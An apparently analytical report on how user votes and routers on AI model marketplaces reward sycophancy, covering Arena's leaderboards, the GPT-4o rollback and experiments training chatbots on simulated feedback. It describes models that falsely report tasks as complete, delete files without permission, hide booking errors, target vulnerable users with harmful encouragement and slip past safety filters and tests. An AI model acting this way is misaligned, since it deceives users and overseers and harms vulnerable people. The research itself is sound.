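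Arena has left in place the main incentive to test many variants. A developer can still withdraw an unreleased model without anyone else learning its score. The policy reserves only 20% of comparisons for pairs of public models, so private models may take part in up to 80%. The preliminary label reduces the reward for luck, but developers can still select whichever variants voters prefer.

Arena's entry rules have also become stricter for small developers. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed third-party services built on other companies' models, as long as they were labeled. The current policy admits only "first-party foundation models", which seems to rule out the fine-tunes by outside developers that platforms like Chaiverse were built for. The version that Arena published in April 2026 does not include this restriction.

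### Clear layout and confident error

Some traits that win votes are also good for users, such as headings and bold text, which can help people find what they need. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which such visual cues improved how much people remembered and how well they applied it. The studies covered teaching materials rather than chatbots, but they suggest that a preference for clear layout is mostly harmless.

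On Compar:IA, being longer raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers but by only 6.3% among longer ones. This may be because users want a complete answer and gain little from more text after that. A developer who makes long answers even longer to gain that 6.3% may therefore be adding padding.

A warm reply about a birthday cake is harmless, but an enthusiastic reply to a user who describes a reckless investment can do damage. Warmth of that kind is hard to distinguish from sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Arena's tone categories would count both replies as very positive, so a regression that subtracts the average benefit of cheerfulness would treat them alike.

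A confident wrong answer is harmful whenever it wins a vote. Suppose a user asks for a drug dose and gets two answers, one with the wrong dose in a bold heading and the other with a request for the patient's weight, which the dose depends on. A user who doesn't know the right dose may well prefer the first. The Compar:IA data don't include whether answers were correct, so they can't be used to measure how often this happens. The estimated effect of bold text in those data was largest for politics (+63.7%), law (+43.9%) and medicine (+36.0%), where many users would struggle to check an answer. This may be a warning sign, but the estimates for small subject groups are imprecise, and legal and medical answers may also need more emphasis.

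Arena has met a similar problem with agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. It observed agents leaving part of a job undone and presenting the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't open every file could easily vote for such an agent. The Agent Arena leaderboard, which Arena launched in June 2026, therefore replaces pairwise votes with records of what happened during the task, such as whether the agent tried to use tools that don't exist. Some of its signals still rely on users, such as whether they mark a task as successful, and a bluff that fools the user would count as a success.

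Behavioural signals can also reward the wrong trait. One of Agent Arena's first measures, steerability, recorded whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that made none earned nothing. Arena changed the formula in September 2026 to credit work that needed no correction. The following month it introduced the Alignment Index, a separate leaderboard that measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims that a task is complete.

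For ordinary chat, an operator could mix questions with known answers into blind comparisons and count how often a confident wrong answer beats a hesitant correct one. It could then repeat the comparison after telling users which answer was right. Users would probably still like the headings, but if they no longer preferred the confident answer, they had voted for it because they didn't know it was wrong, and the ranking should not reward those votes.

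## Arena's router: sending traffic by past votes

On 4 February 2026, Arena released Max, a router that reads each prompt and uses more than five million past votes to pick a model to answer it (Arena, 2026). The behaviors that win comparisons on Arena can now bring a model more conversations as well as a higher rank.

### A separate leaderboard for every prompt

The simplest router would send every prompt to the model with the highest overall score, but that model may be mediocre at a particular task. Questions about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so they barely affect the ranking. A reliable SQL leaderboard would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL questions. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Arena would have to collect around a million votes to get them.

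Their solution is to predict the leaderboard from the text of the prompt. They took small language models and replaced the final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a rating for each of 130 models. They trained these modified models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. The ratings work as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, except that each depends on the prompt.

The router picks whichever model has the highest predicted rating for the prompt. In January 2025 the researchers entered several versions of it on Arena as if they were ordinary models. The best version, which chose among 34 models, scored 1,389, while the best single model, Gemini-exp-1206, scored 1,364. A 25-point lead implies a win rate of about 54%. The gap grew to 51 points between the two systems' scores in their weakest categories, because the router could avoid models that were bad at a given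 task. It sent many maths prompts to OpenAI's o1 and many creative ones to Gemini.

The largest version of the router also beat every model in its pool on LiveBench, a test of 1,000 questions with checkable answers. This is good evidence that votes help identify which models are correct, at least in subjects such as maths and coding. LiveBench doesn't cover medical or personal advice, where voters are more likely to reward a confident mistake.

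### How Max divides the traffic

Arena didn't say in its announcement whether Max uses this method, though one version's codename, theta-hat, is also the name of the symbol Frick and colleagues use for their trained model. That version ranked first on the overall leaderboard with a score of 1,500 and also led the major categories, including coding and maths.

A second version, which takes speed into account, scored 1,495. By the rating formula, the slower version would win only about 50.7% of votes against it. According to Arena, the faster one starts replying more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Arena made it the default in Direct Chat, where users talk to one model at a time. Since May 2026, Max has also been the default there for images, search and front-end coding.

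Max can send most prompts to the leading model, though not all. It sent 62% of battle prompts that included an image to OpenAI's gpt-5.2-chat-latest. Arena attributes a gain of 12 points, equivalent to a win rate of 51.7%, to sending the other 38% to other models. Max finished 3 points ahead of the best single model and was more than 20 seconds faster. Arena describes Max's choices as diverse on text prompts and more concentrated on search.

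Speed affects which models get traffic. In front-end coding, Max used versions of Claude Opus 4.5 more than their scores would suggest, largely because they finished sooner. Arena sets how much speed counts. For editing a single image, it gave more weight to quality, and Max sent much of its traffic to the top model. For editing several images, it gave more weight to speed, and Max came second on the leaderboard but was 22 seconds faster than the leader. By changing these weights, Arena can move traffic between companies, some of which are its own customers, even if the votes stay the same.

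Past votes can also rank models that few people have tried. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), its AutoEval feature has scored models since July with reward models built on millions of user preferences. If a router used these scores, earlier voters' tastes would determine a new model's initial traffic. A model with an unfamiliar but useful style could start at a disadvantage.

### Routing through the API

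Programmers can also use Arena's router from their own software, through an API. Besides the "auto" mode described earlier, the API has a "fast" mode, which prefers quicker models that meet a minimum standard of quality. According to Arena's *Limitations*, "auto" runs on an early version of Max and may perform unevenly across subjects. The service is a research preview, so its behaviour can change without notice.

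Both modes use live leaderboard rankings, but the software can fall back on stored ones. In "auto", the router normally chooses a model for the first message and keeps it for the rest of the session. Suppose a customer types "hi" to a pharmacy's chatbot and the router picks a model that is good at greetings. Six messages later, the same model has to answer when she asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner. Programmers can avoid this by setting the router to choose again at every turn.

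Keeping the same model throughout a session also delays corrections. If Arena found a fault in a model and lowered its rank, sessions already using that model would continue with it unless Arena withdrew it. The API shows the programmer which model answered each request, so a company that keeps these records could later trace a harmful answer to the model that produced it.

Arena doesn't mention safety as a routing criterion on its pages about routing modes, limitations and getting started. The models keep whatever safeguards their developers built in, but a minimum quality standard based on votes wouldn't exclude a model that users like and shouldn't trust.

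Arena does have measurements it could use. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as votes. In October it published its Alignment Index, which compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which agents did real work. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. It is unclear whether Max uses either measure. Four days after publishing the index, Arena (2026) released a version of Max for agents, which it promoted for its performance and for costing 37% less than top models.

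### What paying customers choose

Programmers can also bypass the router and request a specific model. OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models through one service, publishes usage figures. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), Chinese open-weight models accounted for more than 45% of OpenRouter's tokens in June 2026. Anthropic's models accounted for about 12.3% of tokens but a much larger share of spending, because they cost more.

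People use some of the cheaper models for programming. MiniMax M3, from a Chinese developer, was near the top of OpenRouter's programming list, and Digital Applied attributes this to adoption and price rather than proven quality. Customers who pay per token have a reason to accept a slightly worse answer at a much lower price, but Arena voters pay nothing for either answer.

Token counts also give the most weight to the heaviest users. One agent working through a large codebase can use as many tokens as thousands of short chats. OpenRouter sells a wide choice of models, so it has an interest in showing that customers want one. Its figures also leave out everyone who buys directly from a developer.

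### Routing by personal taste

A router can also learn what each user likes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates how much this would help, using about 115,000 votes from English-language Arena comparisons. A language model scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers then estimated how much voters value accuracy, various style features and the answering model itself, and how much these tastes differ between people.

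Accuracy mattered most. With style held equal, an answer with an accuracy score of 7 beat one with a score of 3 in 73% of comparisons. But an answer with a perfect score beat one with a 7 only 57% of the time, while an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time. A developer whose model is already fairly accurate could therefore gain more votes by making its answers longer than by fixing the remaining errors.

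The researchers next simulated 1,000 users and collected answers from ten models to 4,916 prompts. They compared several routers with a baseline that always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model for the average user. Some routers could read all ten answers before choosing one, and others had to choose a model in advance.

| What the router knows | Win rate if it reads all ten answers first | Win rate if it picks a model in advance |
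|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 54% | 50% |
| The prompt and tastes learned from 40 votes | 60% | 54% |
| The prompt and the user's exact tastes | 65% | 56% |

Generating ten answers and discarding nine is expensive, so the right-hand column is closer to what most platforms could afford. The 50% in that column seems to conflict with the results of Frick and colleagues, whose router also chose a model before seeing any answers and did better with real voters than any single model. The difference may come from the training data. Frick and colleagues' router learned from up to 1.5 million votes, while Fradkin and colleagues had fewer than 5,000 prompts for learning how each model would answer, and they attribute much of the shortfall to errors in those predictions.

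All of these win rates come from simulated choices. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a person's tastes stay the same from one conversation to the next, and personal routing helps only if they do.

### Variety and shared mistakes

If tastes do last, personal routing makes one model less likely to take over, and a model that a minority of users strongly prefer can survive. The router given only the prompt sent Gemini 61% of the traffic. Adding the user's exact tastes cut the leading model's share to 29%, and the eight models outside the top two answered more than half of the prompts.

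In the earlier traffic example, a flattering variant won 55% of votes against a candid one. If 45% of users consistently prefer candour, a router personalised to each user would keep sending them to the candid variant. But a 55% win rate could also mean that every user picks flattery slightly more often than not. In that case, the same router would send everyone to the flattering variant.

A platform could also satisfy different tastes with a single model. When Fradkin and colleagues gave Gemini written instructions based on each user's tastes, its answers beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time. One company's model could then keep all the traffic and adapt its style to each person. Links accounted for 42% of the improvement from these instructions, and the simulated users valued a link whether or not it worked.

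Personal routing becomes dangerous when a user prefers a wrong answer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users wrongly believe antibiotics cure colds. One model corrects them and another agrees with them. The 900 informed users vote for the correct answer 80% of the time, and the 100 mistaken users vote for the wrong one 70% of the time. The correct model wins 75% of all votes, so a router based on the average user sends everyone to it. A personal router sends the 100 mistaken users to the model that agrees with them, even though they most need the correction.

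Fradkin and colleagues didn't test for shared errors, but some of their results point to the risk. They estimate that 16% of users give no weight to accuracy, so a router that followed those users' tastes wouldn't select for accuracy either. This figure assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. When they dropped that assumption, an estimate in which 10% of users mildly prefer inaccurate answers fit the data about equally well. The personal router also chose models with an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini, though a lower-scoring model can still answer a particular question correctly.

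### Maximal lotteries

A platform can also spread traffic without learning anything about individual users. A maximal lottery is a voting method that gives each model a probability of being chosen, so that no single model would beat the mixture on average. The shares p solve:

maximise over p: the smallest value, across all models j, of Σᵢ pᵢMᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is model i's share of the traffic, and Mᵢⱼ is the proportion of votes i wins against j minus the proportion it loses.

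Suppose model A beats model B with 60% of votes, B beats model C with 70%, and C beats A with 55%. If each pair has the same number of votes, B has the most wins overall and a Bradley–Terry leaderboard puts it first. A router that follows the leaderboard would send everyone to B, although most users who compare A and B prefer A. The maximal lottery gives A 57% of the traffic, B 14% and C 29%. Each of the three models wins half the time against this mixture.

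The method also removes one benefit of submitting duplicates, a tactic that can distort Arena's ranking. If a developer enters an exact copy of a model, the copy and the original split the original's share, and the other models' shares stay the same.

A maximal lottery spreads traffic only when no model beats all the others. If one does, it gets all the traffic, even if it wins only 51% of the votes in each comparison. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens on Arena's pooled data, where the lottery chooses only Gemini 2.5 Pro.

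They propose a robust version that divides voters into groups and maximises the mixture's win rate in the group where that rate is lowest. When they grouped Arena's votes by the language of the prompt, the robust mixture split traffic among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, this kind of mixture did better in the worst-served groups and slightly worse in the best-served ones.

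Neither version would stop flattery from spreading if every group preferred it, because a model that wins in every group gets all the traffic. But Khalaf and colleagues show that an operator can add other requirements to the calculation, such as a maximum cost or a minimum score on an outside test. Suppose the flattering variant scores 60 on a test of honesty and the candid one scores 90. If the operator requires an average score of at least 75 across all traffic, the flattering variant can get at most half of that traffic, however many votes it wins.

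## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later the company began withdrawing it because it flattered users. OpenAI had chosen this version from several candidates using votes that a model marketplace would also collect: thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and usage. ChatGPT differs from a marketplace in that OpenAI makes every version itself.

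In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the updated model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI added in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

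### A reward based on thumbs-up clicks

OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers these clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. The company believes the new reward and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

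Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer leads by 0.68 to 0.58. At 50%, the flattering answer leads by 0.70 to 0.65, so training makes flattery more common even though the primary signal still favours candour. In this example, the flattering answer leads whenever feedback makes up more than 40% of the total. OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights.

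The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. For example, if a model favours candour over flattery by 0.20 and each of three changes shifts it 0.08 toward flattery, candour will stay ahead in every separate test, but the three changes combined will put flattery ahead by 0.04.

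### The tests, the launch and the rollback

The update's results generally looked good in OpenAI's offline tests, which cover subjects such as maths, coding and personality. OpenAI's safety tests focused mostly on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems.

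The A/B test added little independent evidence, because a model trained on thumbs-up clicks should do well when the company counts thumbs-up clicks, whether or not its answers are good.

Some expert testers who talked with the model before launch said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

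*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gave a fuller account of the choice. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously. By their account, engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one of these versions, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

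According to the same reporting, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. The company released HH anyway. If the reporting is right, return visits didn't correct the bias in users' preferences, although Chai's experiments might have given reason to hope they would. But Chai measured returns after thirty days, not from one day to the next.

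Complaints began as soon as OpenAI released the update. One user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The public may have noticed the flattery so quickly because people could compare their conversations. A user in an A/B test sees only the praise for her own ideas and may think she deserves it, but the pattern is obvious when thousands of people post that ChatGPT has called them geniuses.

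The rollback didn't remove all the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, which was also sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. The flattery stayed because it came with those improvements, which resembles the trait hitchhiking described earlier.

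The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for all of these cases. Individual cases also don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. As in the Belgian case, some of the people affected were heavy users, and their heavy use would count as success on engagement measures.

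### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It promised to act on testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an opt-in early testing phase for users, and said it would announce even small updates. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training.

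These rules address the mistake directly, but the company still had a commercial reason to please users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Do users reward sycophancy?

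The A/B test alone can't show whether users preferred HH for its flattery, because HH differed from the other candidates in other ways. Users may have liked its better coding. Controlled experiments can hold the other differences roughly constant.

The best-known experiments appear in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first compared advice from 11 leading models with advice from people. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For 2,000 posts in which a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

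They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Compared with those who received criticism, people who received sycophantic replies were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 21% to 28% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. But they rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6% to 9% more and, in the live conversations, were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

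These results support the worry about votes, but they come from comparing praise with disapproval, with no neutral reply. Some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism. The outcomes were also mostly stated intentions, and all the participants lived in the United States.

In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. All three had the same instructions on tone. When asked which chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

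The paper's test statistic implies that the other two chatbots received about 25% and 20% of the choices. If people's preferences between two chatbots don't depend on whether a third is available, the sycophantic one would win about 69% of votes against its closer rival, a much larger advantage than the 55% in the earlier traffic example.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Throughout, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, but votes after each conversation would not have measured it and would have favoured the chatbot that caused it.

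In another of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found on willingness to apologise may therefore come from the criticism in their comparison group.

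### Evidence of a limit

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report the main evidence that users do not always want more flattery. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then made their choice with no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic.

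The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it narrowed the gap between people with opposite initial leanings by about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the gap to grow. A likely explanation is that the chatbot's advice contained useful information and users allowed for its bias. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

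Participants slightly disliked the extra sycophancy. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help reconcile these findings. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with about 400 people, who either discussed political questions or wrote emails. On five-point scales, people in the discussions rated a version told to put accuracy before agreement 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.64 lower for satisfaction than the ordinary model. But two versions told to be more sycophantic did no better than the ordinary one.

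Together, these studies suggest that approval rises with agreeableness up to roughly the level of today's models and then levels off. Votes on a marketplace might then do little to make ordinary models more sycophantic, but a developer who made her model much more candid would lose votes. The point where approval levels off may be higher for personal conversations than for economic decisions, and it may also depend on the kind of flattery. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people tend to like an AI that seems excited about their ideas, but not one that seems obsequious.

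A developer whose model is candid can recover some votes by making its replies more courteous. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite replies that told people they were in the wrong, so that the replies acknowledged the other person's view without changing the conclusion. In an experiment with 200 participants, the rewriting raised ratings of human replies by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, but raised ratings of AI replies by only 0.13 points, probably because the AI replies were already fairly courteous.

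### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusions more. Many users protested. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that they described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute therapist, and its successors as "cold" and "soulless". OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users. When OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would end programmers' access to the model in February, users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o.

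Some users were clearly attached to the model. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote that GPT-4o had been "like a friend of my heart" and that they had cried all morning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) compares the protests with the earlier distress of users of the companion app Replika when it cut back its romantic features.

Users' attachment to a model can protect it from removal, even if nobody intended this. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who regards this as a safety concern in its own right, because users may resist the withdrawal of a model that influences them emotionally. A marketplace operator could face the same resistance when removing a popular submitted model. But the people who protested were not a random sample of users, so their numbers don't show how common attachment was.

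The protesters may also have lost something valuable. Some complained about GPT-5's performance, including a user who found that it struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. Others may have had few places to go for support. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of how LGBTQ+ people use chatbots, a transgender participant said that the search for affirming resources could be long and disheartening, and that some of what existed was transphobic. Other participants disliked the chatbots' flattery, and one called chatbots a "yes man".

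These views are compatible. The same warmth could comfort a lonely person and encourage someone with a delusion, and a platform that measures only votes or return visits would count both conversations as successes. OpenAI has since let users choose among several personalities, which may satisfy people who miss GPT-4o's tone. But the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that many users will pick a more sycophantic personality if one is offered.

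### Measuring sycophancy in late 2026

Researchers can measure sycophancy by checking how often a model agrees with a view the user has stated, or by challenging a correct answer to see whether the model abandons it. For personal advice, they can count how often the model validates the user or accepts the user's account without question. They can also describe one conflict from each side and see whether the model tells both people they did nothing wrong. Naveed and Fain used all of these methods on GPT-5.4-mini.

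| Measure | Instructed to put accuracy first | No special instructions | Instructed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's stated view on questions about language research | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Gives a correct final answer after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Validates the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 71.6% |
| Clears both sides of the same conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 62.7% |

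A neutral score on the first measure would be 50%. All three versions scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test in which no user expressed an opinion, so an ordinary capability test would not have distinguished the version that kept its correct answers from the one that abandoned nearly all of them.

Results for newer models depend on the measure. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, the latest of them available in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the bias has shown no clear trend since 2024.

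Isley and colleagues found much less deference in moral advice. They described each conflict once from the user's point of view and once from a neutral one, then compared how much fault the model assigned to the user. A score of 0.5 means the point of view made no difference on average, and a higher score means the model sided with the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. These results don't contradict those of Conlon and Schwardmann, because a model can reach the same judgement from both descriptions and still mention more points in the user's favour.

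Isley and colleagues also warn that measures of sycophancy based on validation and tone can penalise politeness. When they made human replies more courteous without changing the conclusion, the replies scored as more sycophantic. A marketplace that subtracted points for sycophancy measured this way could discourage tactful disagreement.

Courtesy carries some risk. Simply telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive to the user's view raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56, which means it had begun to take the user's side. When the model instead wrote its answer first and then reworded it, the score was 0.48, and the replies were still much more receptive than before.

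## Two experiments on training models to please an audience

The GPT-4o update combined a reward for thumbs-up clicks with several other changes, so it can't show what users' approval alone teaches a model. Two laboratory experiments come closer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to write messages that simulated shoppers, voters and social media users would prefer. Harmful behaviour usually became more common in both experiments, but neither had rival developers training models against each other.

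### Simulated users and their clicks

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already been through safety training. They put it in four settings where a harmful reply could please the user.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes a harmful urge, such as drinking or stealing, and wants approval | Encourage it |
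| Booking | A user wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking software returns an error that only the model can see | Claim the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

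Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played most of the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini replaced it in the advice setting, where Llama's behaviour wasn't realistic enough. Each reply's score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probability, so a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 6 gave a score of 7.4.

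Real users only occasionally give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, mostly when a reply is especially good or bad. To imitate this, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. A batch of 160 conversations produced ten good examples and ten bad ones. They then used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) to train the model to give replies like the good examples more often and replies like the bad ones less often. The updated model talked to a new batch of users, and the loop continued until ratings stopped rising. A developer who downloads feedback from Chaiverse, retrains her model and resubmits it follows much the same loop.

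In the first runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Despite the model's safety training, harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked whether she could sell medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on hiding it. The researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights.

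These runs show that the reward can overcome safety training, but they assume an audience that wants bad advice, and most people who ask a therapist about their drinking don't want bad advice.

### Targeting 2% of users

Williams and colleagues next made the therapy users more realistic by mixing susceptible users, who rewarded encouragement, with others who rewarded sound advice. Each user came with a short profile, like the notes a chatbot keeps in its memory, which described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

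To see why training favours this, suppose the 2% of users who are susceptible rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while the other 98% rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8.

| The model's strategy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Give everyone sound advice | 7.92 |
| Encourage only the susceptible users | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average by only 0.10 points, so an operator who watches the average would hardly notice it. The effect on a leaderboard would also be small. If the targeting model won every vote from the 2% and half the votes from everyone else, it would win 51% overall. Its share of traffic would grow slowly under the proportional rule in the earlier example, but a router that always picks the leader would eventually send it all the traffic.

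The model also learned to target certain users when no profile used the word "gullible". In another run, the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the model learned to target the users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with the original profiles, possibly because describing someone as gullible had made it act more cautiously.

The researchers also tried identical opening situations, so that the model could identify susceptible users only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. Deleting user profiles would therefore make targeting less accurate but not prevent it.

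Real people don't divide neatly into vulnerable and resistant groups. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that susceptibility depends on wording and context. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, and some effects lasted at least a week. Someone who is hard to fool about politics might accept terrible advice during a divorce, so an operator couldn't protect users just by identifying a fixed vulnerable minority.

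### Safeguards that failed and tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting this made little difference, even when safety examples were up to 75% of the data. The added examples did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer while still giving dangerous advice.

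The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried filtering with a general instruction, with written principles and with a five-point harm scale, as well as a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

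In the booking setting, filtering made the deception harder to detect. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, which users would eventually have discovered. Instead it learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, even though its input included the error message and its instructions listed hiding such errors as an example of deception.

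Standard tests also missed much of the behaviour. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users had been susceptible, the differences disappeared. One of the sycophancy tests consists of quiz questions with an added remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. It doesn't include users who want permission to gamble, so the model gets no cue to misbehave.

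Entry review on a marketplace would have the same weakness if reviewers asked every submitted model the same neutral questions. A better test would be to give a model two copies of a realistic conversation that differ only in the user's profile and compare the replies. Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

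Researchers have since built tests specifically for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, whether those techniques change what people believe or do, because a model may use them often even if they rarely work.

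### Evidence since 2024

The work by Williams and colleagues is an early result from an artificial setting in which no real people took part. The booking software always failed, and simulated users in the advice setting who chose the harmful action always enjoyed it. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training on longer ones was unstable.

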